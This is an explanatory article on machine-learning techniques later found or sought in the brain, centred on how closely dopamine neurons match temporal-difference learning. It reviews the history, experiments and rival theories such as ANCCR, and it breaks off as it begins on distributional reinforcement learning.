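# The track record of AI techniques later discovered in neuroscience

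## What it means for an AI technique to be found in the brain

Several learning methods that engineers developed for machines have later turned up, or seemed to turn up, in the brain. This raises the questions of how close the match is and what it would mean if engineers and evolution kept arriving at the same solutions. The best-known case involves neurons that release dopamine. Starkweather and Uchida recount that experiments in the 1990s showed these cells fire much like an error signal that computer scientists had devised to train programs to predict reward.

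In Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*, Richard Sutton, who developed that training method with Andrew Barto, calls the match "the biggest interaction between engineering and biology" ever. Sutton is judging his own work, but ACM (2025), the computing society that gave the pair its Turing Award, also says that algorithms of this family offer the best explanations for a wide range of dopamine findings.

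Convergence is when engineers and evolution arrive at the same solution independently. Some people conclude from such cases that only a few practical learning methods exist, so engineers and evolution tend to arrive at the same ones. In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, for example, Jacob Cannell expects human-level AI to run on general-purpose learning algorithms much like the brain's.

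### Neurons, networks and learning

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells. When it fires, an electrical pulse travels down a long fiber called the axon, and the branches at the end release molecules that make the next cells more or less likely to fire. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* gives the human brain about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of those connections, an idea the psychologist Donald Hebb put forward in 1949.

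Artificial neural networks keep that picture but drop nearly all of the biology. Each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight w₁, w₂ and so on, adds up the results, and applies a simple function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Each weight does the job of a synapse. The likeness is limited, though. Quanta Magazine reports that a network needs five to eight layers of such units to reach the complexity of one biological neuron. A single maggot neuron that signals stretching of the body has 130 inputs and 200 outputs.

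Training a network means finding good weights, and the usual method is gradient descent. The engineer feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error E. Every weight w has a slope, ∂E/∂w, which tells how the error would change if that weight alone changed slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

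w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Training repeats this process with the next example, and so on, often millions of times.

The slopes are hardest to get for weights deep inside the network, far from the output where the error is measured. Working out how each connection should change to improve the whole network's result is called credit assignment. Backpropagation solves this problem by passing errors backwards through the layers. A learning rule is the procedure a network or a brain follows to change its connections. Gradient descent with backpropagation gives one such rule, and Hebb's idea that neurons which fire together strengthen their connection gives another.

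Reinforcement learning is used when nobody supplies the right answer. The learner acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well it did), and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Many of these methods keep a running prediction of reward and learn from the reward prediction error, which is the reward received or newly expected minus the reward previously predicted. A program that predicted 3 points and got 5 has an error of +2, so it raises its prediction.

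### Four levels of match

"Found in the brain" can mean very different things. Researchers usually sort these meanings by the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr thought were needed to understand a complex biological system. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, describe the levels as the system's goal, the process that achieves it, and the physical machinery that carries out the process.

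For learning methods, Marr's middle level is too coarse. It covers both how a system encodes things once it has learned and how it came to learn them, and people slide from one to the other all the time. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 paper, lists prediction-error learning and hierarchical attention-based processing side by side as algorithm-level correspondences, though one describes how a system learns and the other how it handles its input. So it helps to separate four levels of match:

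- Behaviour: machine and animal do the same things in the same circumstances, ideally down to the same mistakes.
- Representation: similar patterns of activity encode the same picture, place or sentence in both.
- Learning algorithm: both change their connections by the same rule, or at least compute the same quantities in order to do it.
- Physical mechanism: researchers have identified the cells, synapses and chemicals that carry out the steps.

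Animal conditioning shows why agreement at one level doesn't establish agreement at the next. When food repeatedly follows a tone, animals start to salivate at the tone. *A Primer on Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* gives two candidate algorithms for this: the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a psychologists' model from 1972, and temporal-difference (TD) learning, the method of Sutton and Barto. The Rescorla–Wagner rule makes one correction per trial, while TD learning uses each moment's prediction to correct the one before it. Both predict that the animal will learn to salivate, so salivation alone can't show which rule is at work. Presenting a light before the tone, with no food, can distinguish them. Animals come to value the light too, which TD learning explains naturally, as Hassabis and colleagues note, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule does not. Even if the brain uses TD learning, the algorithm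 doesn't specify whether dopamine neurons or other cells carry the error.

Inferring a learning algorithm from a representation is at least as risky. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained copies of one small image-recognition network with four different learning rules and compared them with brain scans of three people looking at pictures of 720 objects. The networks' accuracy ranged from 75% with backpropagation to 39% with a rule that sends errors back through fixed random connections. Yet in two higher visual areas, Leutenegger could not tell the four trained networks apart by their fit to the scans. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the fit did differ between rules. The scans were noisy, so the comparison may have missed real differences in the higher areas, but the fit there could not have been used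 to identify the learning rule.

Cannell makes the related observation that many different learning algorithms can reproduce features of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data. Cannell takes this as support for the idea of one general learning system, but it also makes it harder to find out which algorithm the brain uses.

### Which came first

The order of discovery matters because if engineers took an idea from the brain, finding it there isn't evidence of convergence. Convolutional networks, an image-recognition design that drew on recordings from the visual cortex, are the standard example of the neuroscience coming first.

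The Kalman filter tracks a moving object from noisy measurements by repeatedly correcting a running estimate. According to Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI*, Rudolf Kálmán proposed it in 1960, and NASA engineers extended it for navigation to the Moon. In 1995 cognitive scientists at MIT found that it predicted how people move a hand towards a target in the dark, and in 2007 theorists proposed a neural circuit that could compute it. Murray knows of no conclusive evidence for such a circuit. The AI technique clearly came first, but the match is only with behaviour.

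Often neither field has a clear claim to priority because both drew on older psychology or mathematics, as happened with reward learning. While psychologists were modelling conditioning, applied mathematicians were building algorithms on Markov decision processes, a 1950s framework for making choices when outcomes are partly random. Some of those algorithms shared important features with the psychologists' models, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Hassabis and colleagues describe temporal-difference (TD) learning as "inextricably intertwined" with research on animal conditioning. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, a 2026 paper, instead emphasizes control theory and treats the dopamine link as a later convergence. Both accounts can be right. Psychology helped to supply the idea of learning from surprise, but nobody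 got the algorithm by studying dopamine neurons, so the order of discovery can differ between levels of match.

People sometimes disagree about whether an AI technique was borrowed from neuroscience at all. In today's language models, attention weighs how relevant each word is to the others. Hassabis and colleagues count it among the ideas that neuroscience inspired. But according to Murray, the translation researchers who introduced it in 2014 were just trying to handle long sentences, and took nothing from an attention-like model that neuroscientists had published in 1998.

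### Gershman's argument

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman examined the claim that neuroscience drove AI forward. He concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain while "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction". His reasoning, as quoted by Murray, is that the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve, and engineers are paid to solve problems rather than to explain the brain. Algorithms that suit the problem often turn out to be good models of brain function.

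Hassabis and colleagues say nearly the opposite, that deep learning and reinforcement learning both began with ideas from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, a short history of the field, adds examples such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and drew on the randomness of real neurons. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* credits psychologists and computer scientists jointly with backpropagation and convolutional networks.

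This is partly a disagreement about what counts as an idea. Much of what neuroscience supplied was a starting point that engineers had to turn into something that worked, and "loosely inspired" describes that fairly. For recent AI, Gershman's side has the stronger case. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that transformers, the networks behind current language models, lack the recurrent loops found throughout the brain.

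Gershman does leave neuroscience a more modest role, which is to look for convergence. In a passage that Murray quotes, Gershman says that when an algorithm engineers devised later shows up in neuroscientists' data, this is "a pretty good clue" that the engineers are on the right track, at least if the aim is human-like intelligence. Hassabis and colleagues had said much the same seven years earlier, so the two camps agree on this point.

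Neuroscientists tend to find what they already know how to look for. Murray notes that they returned to the topic of attention only after engineers had made it famous. One commenter under Cannell's essay complained that whatever AI technique is popular, somebody will announce that the brain works that way. A search that starts from engineers' techniques will miss any method the brain uses that no engineer has thought of, so convergence may look more common than it is.

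### How researchers test a claim

Most claims begin with a correlation. Researchers record from neurons, calculate what the algorithm would produce at each moment, and check whether the activity rises and falls with it. A correlation alone is weak evidence, because many quantities rise and fall together. Leutenegger found that a single number per picture, its brightness, matched activity in V1 as well as the best of the networks tested.

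For representations the standard tool is the encoding model: a fitted mapping, usually linear, from a network's activity to recorded brain activity. Researchers fit the mapping on part of the data, use it to predict the responses they held back, and score the correlation between prediction and recording. Since a neuron's response varies even when the same picture appears twice, no model can score a perfect 1. The highest score any model could reach is the noise ceiling. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula for the simplest case, in which the same stimulus appears n times and the model predicts the average response:

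noise ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

S is the variance in the response that comes from the stimulus, and N is the variance of the noise on a single presentation. Suppose N is four times S. With one presentation the ceiling is √(1/5), about 0.45, and with sixteen it is √(1/1.25), about 0.89. A raw score of 0.4 is therefore close to the ceiling with one presentation but less than half of it with sixteen.

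Noise in brain recordings limits how well any model can predict them, so researchers divide a model's score by this limit, called the noise ceiling. If they set the ceiling too low, the model's adjusted score comes out too high. Maier and colleagues found that existing methods set it too low in various settings. One common method does so when the part of the brain's response driven by the stimulus changes between repeats.

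In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a further test, which a model passes if it differs from a brain no more than brains differ from one another. By this measure, models reach roughly 90% on some standard recordings from the higher visual cortex of macaques, but fall far short in a region of the frontal cortex.

Even a high score is limited evidence that a network resembles the brain. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, point out that the best networks explained 60% of the variance in that same visual area, while networks substantially worse at recognising images explained just 5% less. On brain scans, untrained networks scored only 5–10% lower than trained ones in most visual regions. A linear mapping can fit well even when the two patterns of activity differ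 greatly in other respects.

The result can also depend on choices in the analysis. Leutenegger's main result was that an untrained network scored 0.03 higher than one trained with backpropagation on similarity to V1. When a later analysis put the network's units on a common scale, the untrained network scored 0.011 lower, and Leutenegger now describes the original result as not robust.

Encoding models also can't settle questions about learning, because they compare a network and a brain after both have learned. To identify the learning rule, researchers have to observe how activity changes during learning. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Aran Nayebi and colleagues trained many artificial networks under different rules and showed that a simple classifier could identify the type of rule from summary statistics alone. When measurements were noisy or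 incomplete, statistics of activity were more reliable than statistics of connection strengths. Activity is also much easier to record.

*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) uses a more direct method. It predicts how each of two rival rules would shift a network's activity between early and late trials, then correlates each prediction with the actual shift. In simulation, this identified the right rule, provided the two rules pushed activity in sufficiently different directions. In both studies the right answer was known in advance, which is not the case with a living animal.

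A prediction made before the data is stronger evidence than a fit made afterwards, because nobody can adjust the model to match the results. Interventions are stronger evidence still. With optogenetics, experimenters genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. If a burst of firing is the error that drives learning, then triggering it artificially should cause learning that would not otherwise happen, and suppressing it should prevent learning that would. A signal that merely accompanies learning could pass every correlational test but fail this one. All of these tests also need to compare the technique with a rival theory. Salivation at a tone shows that an animal has learned, but it doesn't favor TD learning over Rescorla–Wagner because both predict it.

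### What each verdict requires

A verdict applies to a claim at a stated level, so one technique can do well on representation and badly on learning.

A match is confirmed when independent groups have observed what the algorithm predicts, interventions have had the predicted effect, and the main rival explanations have done worse on the same tests. For representations, the intervention can be showing new images designed using a network and checking whether the neurons respond as predicted. A match is partly confirmed when solid evidence supports some of the claim but an essential piece is missing. For instance, researchers may have found the signal but not shown that learning depends on it.

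A match is contested when researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, or when a rival explanation fits the evidence about as well. A match has failed if a test that could have detected it did not, or if the original result disappeared under better controls. Missing evidence alone doesn't make a match a failure, so the 2007 circuit for the Kalman filter counts as a proposal that still lacks a conclusive test.

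## Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Neuroscientists have spent almost thirty years testing how closely dopamine neurons match temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method for learning predictions when outcomes are delayed. A backgammon player who loses on the sixtieth move may have made the mistake on the twentieth, and a learner that waits for the result has to remember every move and then guess which one mattered. TD learning instead corrects each prediction using the next one. If a player's estimated chance of winning drops from 70% to 40% in one turn, TD learning lowers the earlier estimate without waiting for the result.

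### The TD error

The learner divides its experience into states, such as "light on" or "waiting". Each state has a value, V, which is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come from there. On every move from one state to the next, the learner calculates the TD error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here δ is the error and r is the reward received on the way. V(current state) is the old prediction, and V(next state) is the prediction one step later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, each extra step of waiting takes 10% off a reward's value. So r + γV(next state) is a slightly better-informed estimate of what V(current state) was meant to predict, and δ is the gap between them. The learner then closes part of that gap:

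V(current state) ← V(current state) + αδ

The learning rate, here written α, sets how large a part.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits through a short pause and then gets juice worth 1. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The time before the light has a fixed value of 0, because the light comes without warning. The light and the pause also start at 0. On trial 1 there is no error until the juice arrives, when δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. This raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On trial 2 there is an error of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 when the pause begins, because the pause now has a value and the light doesn't yet. This raises the value of the light to 0.25. The juice then produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On trial 3 the light produces an error as soon as it appears.

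| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 11 (no juice) | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

By trial 10 almost all of the error has moved from the juice to the light. It can't move any earlier, because nothing predicts the light. On trial 11 the experimenter withholds the juice, and the error at the moment the juice was due is about 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Nothing visible happens then, so the error comes entirely from the failed prediction, which makes it a distinctive signal to look for in a neuron.

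### How TD learning met dopamine

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found that if a rat already knows that a light means food, and a sound is then added to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. This effect, called blocking, shows that a cue and food occurring close together in time isn't enough for learning. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule in which the prediction from each cue changes on each trial in proportion to an error, the reward minus the total prediction from all the cues present. If the light already predicts all of the food, the error is zero and the rat learns nothing about the sound.

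Their rule did not represent time within a trial, and Sutton and Barto worked on that gap from 1981. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas writes that Sutton aimed to turn the existing mathematical models of conditioning into a machine-learning algorithm. Sutton published the general method in 1988, and he and Barto applied it to conditioning in more detail around 1990.

Meanwhile, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Fribourg was recording from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. Schultz was interested in movement and Parkinson's disease, in which patients lose dopamine. From 1986 the group published a series of recordings showing that these neurons responded to rewards, and then to the cues that came before them. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, who were working in Terrence Sejnowski's laboratory in San Diego, recognised the TD error in these results. Dayan had already published mathematical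 work on when TD learning arrives at the right values. A short conference abstract came out in 1992. *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) gave the full theory, in which firing above and below the normal rate represents errors in predicted reward.

A year later, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the recordings with the equation. In one task, a monkey received juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. Several days later, they fired the burst after the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice did not arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons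 responded in these ways. Apple and juice triggered the same kind of burst, as expected if the neurons signal the amount of reward but not its type.

The timing also exposes a weakness in the simplest version of the theory. Juice that came half a second early or late made the neurons fire again, but only late juice left a dip at the usual time. If the light starts a clock, early juice should leave a dip too, because the clock is still running at the usual time. Presumably the animal treats the juice as the end of the wait, even when it comes early. Schultz and colleagues had given the light a separate value for every moment after it appeared, and they admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of such intervals. TD learning needs states, but the equation doesn't specify what they are, and much of the later argument is about how to define them.

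Researchers have replicated the basic finding with different tasks, species and recording methods. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call it "likely one of the most replicated findings in all of neuroscience" in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*.

### How independent the two sides were

Temporal-difference learning was built from models of conditioning, so it should behave like a conditioned animal, and that behavioural similarity is hardly convergence. Schultz and colleagues write that the algorithm was "originally inspired by behavioral data".

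The match between the TD error and dopamine neurons was a real discovery. The algorithm was not based on dopamine recordings, and Schultz had published the main recordings before anyone compared them with the TD error, so nobody could have designed those experiments to suit the theory. An animal's behaviour also doesn't reveal that its brain contains one widely broadcast signal that moves from reward to cue and goes negative when a reward is missing.

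Still, TD learning and the dopamine findings both trace back to learning in animals. An engineer who starts with a good description of how animals learn is more likely to arrive at what their brains do than one who starts with nothing. This makes dopamine weaker evidence that only a few practical learning methods exist than it would be if TD learning had come out of pure mathematics. But a backgammon program doesn't need to resemble an animal, and engineers kept TD learning because it worked, first at backgammon in the early 1990s and then in many later systems. The two fields probably shared a starting point but made their discoveries separately.

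### Does the signal cause learning?

In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used blocking to test whether dopamine bursts cause learning. In blocking, the reward arrives, but the dopamine neurons stay quiet and the animal learns little. If the animal learns little because the burst is missing, supplying the burst artificially should restore the learning.

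Rats first learned, over 14 or 15 sessions, that a sound signaled sucrose at a port. For four more days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the rats received the same sucrose. The experimental rats had a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, and on those four days one second of laser pulses made the neurons fire at each sucrose delivery. One control group got the laser at the same moments but lacked the protein, and another had the protein but got the laser between trials.

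The next day the experimenters showed all 28 rats the flashing light alone, with no sucrose and no laser. On the first showing, the rats whose neurons had fired along with the sucrose spent more time at the port than either control group. The effect was short-lived, and averaged over three showings, the difference between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.055). When Steinberg and colleagues paired the stimulation with one of two equally liked flavors, the rats' preference didn't shift, which suggests that the stimulation didn't work by making the sucrose more enjoyable.

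They also tested the opposite situation, in which rats that expected sucrose got water or nothing. Rats normally soon stop coming to the port when this happens. Those that received stimulation when the sucrose failed to arrive kept coming more than the controls did, though less than before, and some of the difference remained a day later with the laser off.

Other groups have tested negative prediction errors. Chang and colleagues, cited by Dudhabhate and Costa, found in 2016 that briefly silencing dopamine neurons mimics a natural negative error. In 2018 they found that brief pauses in firing, but not prolonged ones, could turn a cue into a signal that reward would not come. The duration matters because a TD error is momentary, which helps distinguish it from a general lack of dopamine. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, reports that adding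 laser stimulation to juice made monkeys' dopamine neurons respond more strongly to the picture that came before it. The monkeys came to prefer that picture within 20 to 25 repetitions.

So the bursts can cause learning, but it is less clear what the animal learns. In TD learning, an error changes one number, the value of the earlier state. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which rats received artificial dopamine bursts while learning which events followed which. The rats learned to connect the cues before the bursts with what came next, even when no reward was involved, but the cues didn't gain value. This is hard to explain if the dopamine signal only adjusts values. It also limits what the unblocking result can show, because a rat that heads for the port when it sees the light may value the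 light or may simply expect sucrose.

### A circuit that could do the subtraction

Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need to calculate the prediction error: a measure of reward, a measure of how predicted value is changing, a place to add the two, and a way to send the result to the cells that make the predictions. For a long time, the measure of changing value was the least understood, because a neuron has to subtract a prediction from one made a moment later.

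*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, June 2026) reported on mouse experiments by Campbell and colleagues in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. Natural rewards activate many parts of the brain, so the team replaced water with laser stimulation of dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain that receives much of the dopamine. An odor came before each stimulation. D1 neurons, a class of cells in the nucleus accumbens, responded more and more to the odor, as they do when mice learn about natural rewards.

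The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons directly. Dopamine neurons fired a burst and then, after a delay, went quieter. This surprised Uchida, because D1 neurons inhibit other cells, but the pattern is close to what the equation requires. If D1 activity represents value, the immediate burst carries V(next state) and the delayed inhibition subtracts V(current state). The ratio of burst to inhibition would then correspond to γ, so differences in this ratio between animals might help explain why some are more impulsive. The same pattern appeared in untrained mice, which suggests that the circuit can do the calculation before the animal has learned anything.

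The result doesn't settle where the value of a reward comes from, or how different brain areas use the error. Kauê Costa, who was not involved, told Mesa that the team measured changes in the mice's facial expressions, and that showing an effect on choices would strengthen the case. Vijay Namboodiri, the main critic of the TD account, accepts that the study identifies a circuit for the subtraction but says it doesn't completely rule out a rival theory, which also involves a difference in value between the current and previous states.

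### Ramps

In 2013 Howe and colleagues found that dopamine in rats climbs steadily as the animal approaches a reward it fully expects. After enough training, a TD error should be close to zero throughout the approach. Namboodiri explains in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* that the ramp should disappear over repeated runs, because a large error near the goal raises the value of the places just before it, and those higher values shrink the error on the next run.

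The ramp might represent value itself, which rises as the reward gets closer. Uchida's group tested this by teleporting mice within a virtual corridor. A value signal should jump to a new level and stay there, while an error signal should jump only briefly, because it measures the change in value. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Uchida reports brief increases when mice were teleported towards the reward and brief decreases when they were teleported away from it, as the TD equation predicts.

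Samuel Gershman suggested in 2014 that the error may ramp because the brain's estimates of value rise too steeply near the goal. If γ = 0.9 and three places in a row have correct values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the error at each step is zero, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the animal's estimates are instead the squares of those values (0.66, 0.81 and 1), the errors are 0.07 and 0.09, which are positive and grow toward the goal.

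In a 2026 model, the animal has two sources of value. The slow TD system stores a value for each place, while a second system works values out from a map of the surroundings and picks up new information quickly. Both sources contribute to V(next state), but only the stored value is used for V(current state), because that is the value the error corrects. Early on, the map predicts more reward than the stored values do, so the error is positive and ramps up towards the goal. As the stored values catch up, the ramp should fade. Guru and colleagues had already found in 2020 that ramps in mice shrank over long training and came back when the rewards changed. The model would also explain why, in another experiment, a reward at a goal altered the ramp on the next visit even when the animal came by a different route. It doesn't explain how the brain computes the map-based values or how it decides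 which source to rely on.

Dopamine ramps count against the original version of the theory, but they don't refute the idea of a reward prediction error. Namboodiri reasonably objects that the proposed revisions rely on quite different mechanisms but all go by the same name.

### Learning backwards from rewards

Namboodiri's group has proposed a different theory, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). In TD learning, an animal learns what usually follows a cue. In ANCCR, a meaningful event, such as a reward, makes the animal look back for what came before it, much as someone who falls ill thinks back to the last restaurant they ate at. Under this theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough to prompt that search.

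The two questions can have very different answers. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, give the example of a cue that comes before every reward but leads to a reward only 10% of the time. Looking forward, the link is 10%. Looking back, it is 100%. The animal can get from one to the other with Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

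In 2022 the group compared ANCCR with the classic TD model in 11 experiments, and ANCCR predicted dopamine release better in every one. For instance, when mice repeatedly got sugar without warning, the dopamine response grew, while the classic model predicted that it would shrink. But The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* quotes the neuroscientist Joe Paton, who ran the same tests and found that TD models with suitable settings could explain most of the data. Uchida adds that ANCCR has trouble with the basic observation that leaving out a reward that was 90% likely causes a deeper dip in dopamine than leaving out one that was 10% likely.

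Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the competing explanations more directly. They taught 30 mice that an odor led to water 75% of the time. Some of the mice then began to get extra water without warning, while others got the same amount of extra water after a new odor. In both groups, the chance of water without the original odor rose from zero to 50%, while the chance with it stayed at 75%, so the odor now made less difference to the chance of water. The looking-back measure was also the same for both groups. If either measure controlled learning, both groups should have lost interest in the original odor equally.

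Mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to the original odor, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. Mice that got announced water licked as much as before, and their dopamine response fell only a little. TD learning can explain this if the time between trials has its own value. In the worked example that value was fixed at 0, and the error at a well-trained light was 1. If free juice raised the value to 0.4, the error would drop to 0.6. When a new cue announces the extra reward, that cue takes on most of the value, so the value of the time between trials stays low.

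However, the explanation works only with the right states. A version of TD learning with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, while a version in which mice timed the whole task perfectly predicted a fall in both. Namboodiri objects to this freedom to choose states, because anyone who chooses them after seeing the data can fit almost anything. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training artificial networks with TD learning and letting them develop their own states. The networks ended up close to the best hand-built version.

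In January 2026, Jeong and colleagues in the ANCCR group reported a new kind of test. They taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sucrose half of the time, then stopped rewarding A. During this phase, some mice had only unrewarded A trials, while others also had rewarded B trials. After a further phase in which neither tone was rewarded, the rewards resumed. Mice that had experienced only unrewarded A trials relearned A within a few trials, so the old memory had survived. Mice that had also received rewards after B relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% of them never relearned it. ANCCR predicts this, because a reward not preceded by A should weaken the backward link from reward to A.

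Two further results strengthen the experiment's challenge to TD learning. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during the rewards on B trials, the memory of A survived. When they gave the rewarded B sessions only after the mice had stopped responding to A, the memory still disappeared. Some prediction-error models can explain the basic result if the animal sorts its experience into separate contexts, but Jeong and colleagues argue that none of them explains the delayed version. This is a strong result, though it comes from the group that proposed ANCCR, and TD supporters may yet find states that reproduce it. For now, ANCCR also has trouble with an experiment that TD learning explains better.

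### The effect of spacing

In a standard TD model, the modeller chooses the learning rate, and more pairings of cue and reward produce more learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a short tone predicted sucrose. One group had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, 600 seconds apart. Mice took 94 trials on average to learn with the shorter wait and 8.8 with the longer one. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials with the shorter wait and 3.6 with the longer one.

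The two groups needed about the same total time, and nine out of ten trials made no difference. The proportion held for gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, and a similar rule applied when the mice learned to expect shocks. Burke and colleagues show that the rule follows from ANCCR, in which learning happens when a reward prompts the animal to look back at what came before it.

The spacing result is quite strong evidence against the usual account of what the brain does with the error signal, but only weak evidence against the signal itself. TD learning could accommodate the result if α grew with the time between rewards. The equation for δ and the idea that dopamine neurons report it would not have to change. But the original theory gives no reason for α to grow this way, so this is an extra assumption made to match the data.

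### Errors without reward, and effects without learning

Some dopamine neurons signal something other than reward. In 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues studied mice that had to move left or right depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, towards the back of the region that receives most dopamine, the signal followed an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly it had expected to take it. The signal did not depend on whether the action was rewarded. It strengthened whichever link between sound and movement the mouse kept repeating, which is a way of forming habits. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) had already proposed an error of this kind.

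This finding is largely compatible with the TD account. Greenstreet and colleagues found that action errors couldn't support reward-guided learning by themselves, and concluded that the two kinds of error work together. But the finding does rule out treating dopamine as a single signal with a single meaning. Even the neurons that encode reward errors differ from one another, and these differences are relevant to a later refinement of TD learning.

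Researchers also disagree about what the dopamine signal does. Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington think it sets how fast an animal learns. They point out that dopamine neurons usually keep responding to rewards after training, when the classic TD error should have vanished. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prediction error but adds a second effect. In the usual account, a dopamine burst changes behaviour only by changing what the animal has learned. The paper's analysis suggests that a burst also immediately makes the animal respond more. Experiments that measure behaviour while the laser is on may therefore mix the two effects. The unblocking experiment avoids this problem because Steinberg and colleagues tested the rats a day later with the laser off.

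### The verdict at each level

The match with behaviour is partly confirmed. TD learning accounts for blocking, how a cue gains value by predicting another cue, and how animals time their responses, but not for the effect of spacing between trials. These successes are also weak evidence of convergence, because the algorithm was derived partly from theories of animal learning.

Experiments have confirmed that in simple reward tasks, many midbrain dopamine neurons signal something very close to a TD error, particularly those that connect to the nucleus accumbens. Many laboratories have observed this signal, and the teleport experiment distinguished it from a signal of value alone. Artificially induced bursts and pauses in dopamine activity also have roughly the effects that positive and negative errors should have.

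The claim about the learning algorithm is contested. Dopamine bursts can cause learning, but three findings suggest that the brain does something other than adjust stored values as Sutton and Barto described: the rats that linked events without valuing them, the mice whose memories disappeared after unrelated rewards, and the effect of spacing. Newer versions of TD learning can account for some of this evidence, but it is hard to say at what point they stop being the same algorithm.

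Researchers have partly confirmed the physical mechanism. They have a plausible circuit for the subtraction, but they have not yet shown that it guides an animal's choices or traced how the error changes the connections that store the predictions.

Saying "dopamine is the TD error" conflates these claims. The TD error describes many dopamine neurons well, but not necessarily all of them, and evidence for the error signal is not enough to show that the brain uses the whole learning method.

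## Distributional learning, multiple time horizons and eligibility traces

Wolfram Schultz had recorded from dopamine neurons for years before anyone compared their firing with temporal-difference (TD) learning. For three additions to the theory, the order was roughly reversed. Researchers first worked out what a learner could gain from a technique, or what it would need to learn at all, and later looked for the technique in neurons. That should make these cases better evidence of convergence than the basic dopamine result, though the order of events is less clear than it first appears.

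### Learning more than the average

In ordinary TD learning, a value is an average. If one cue always leads to 5 drops of juice and another leads to 0 or 10 drops with equal chance, both end up with a value of 5, and the learner can't tell the safe cue from the gamble. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the whole probability distribution of the return, which is the total discounted reward that follows an action. Their central equation looks like the usual one:

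Z(this state) = R + γZ(next state)

R is the reward received on the way, and each Z is a random quantity instead of a single number, so the equation means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The resulting program kept a histogram of possible returns for every action. It still chose the action with the highest average return, yet it set new records on several Atari video games.

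It isn't obvious why a program that chooses actions by their average return should benefit from learning the whole distribution of returns. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that nearly all the evidence for a benefit came from deep networks, and that simpler learners might not benefit at all. Predicting the whole distribution seems to help partly because it leads a network to learn more informative representations.

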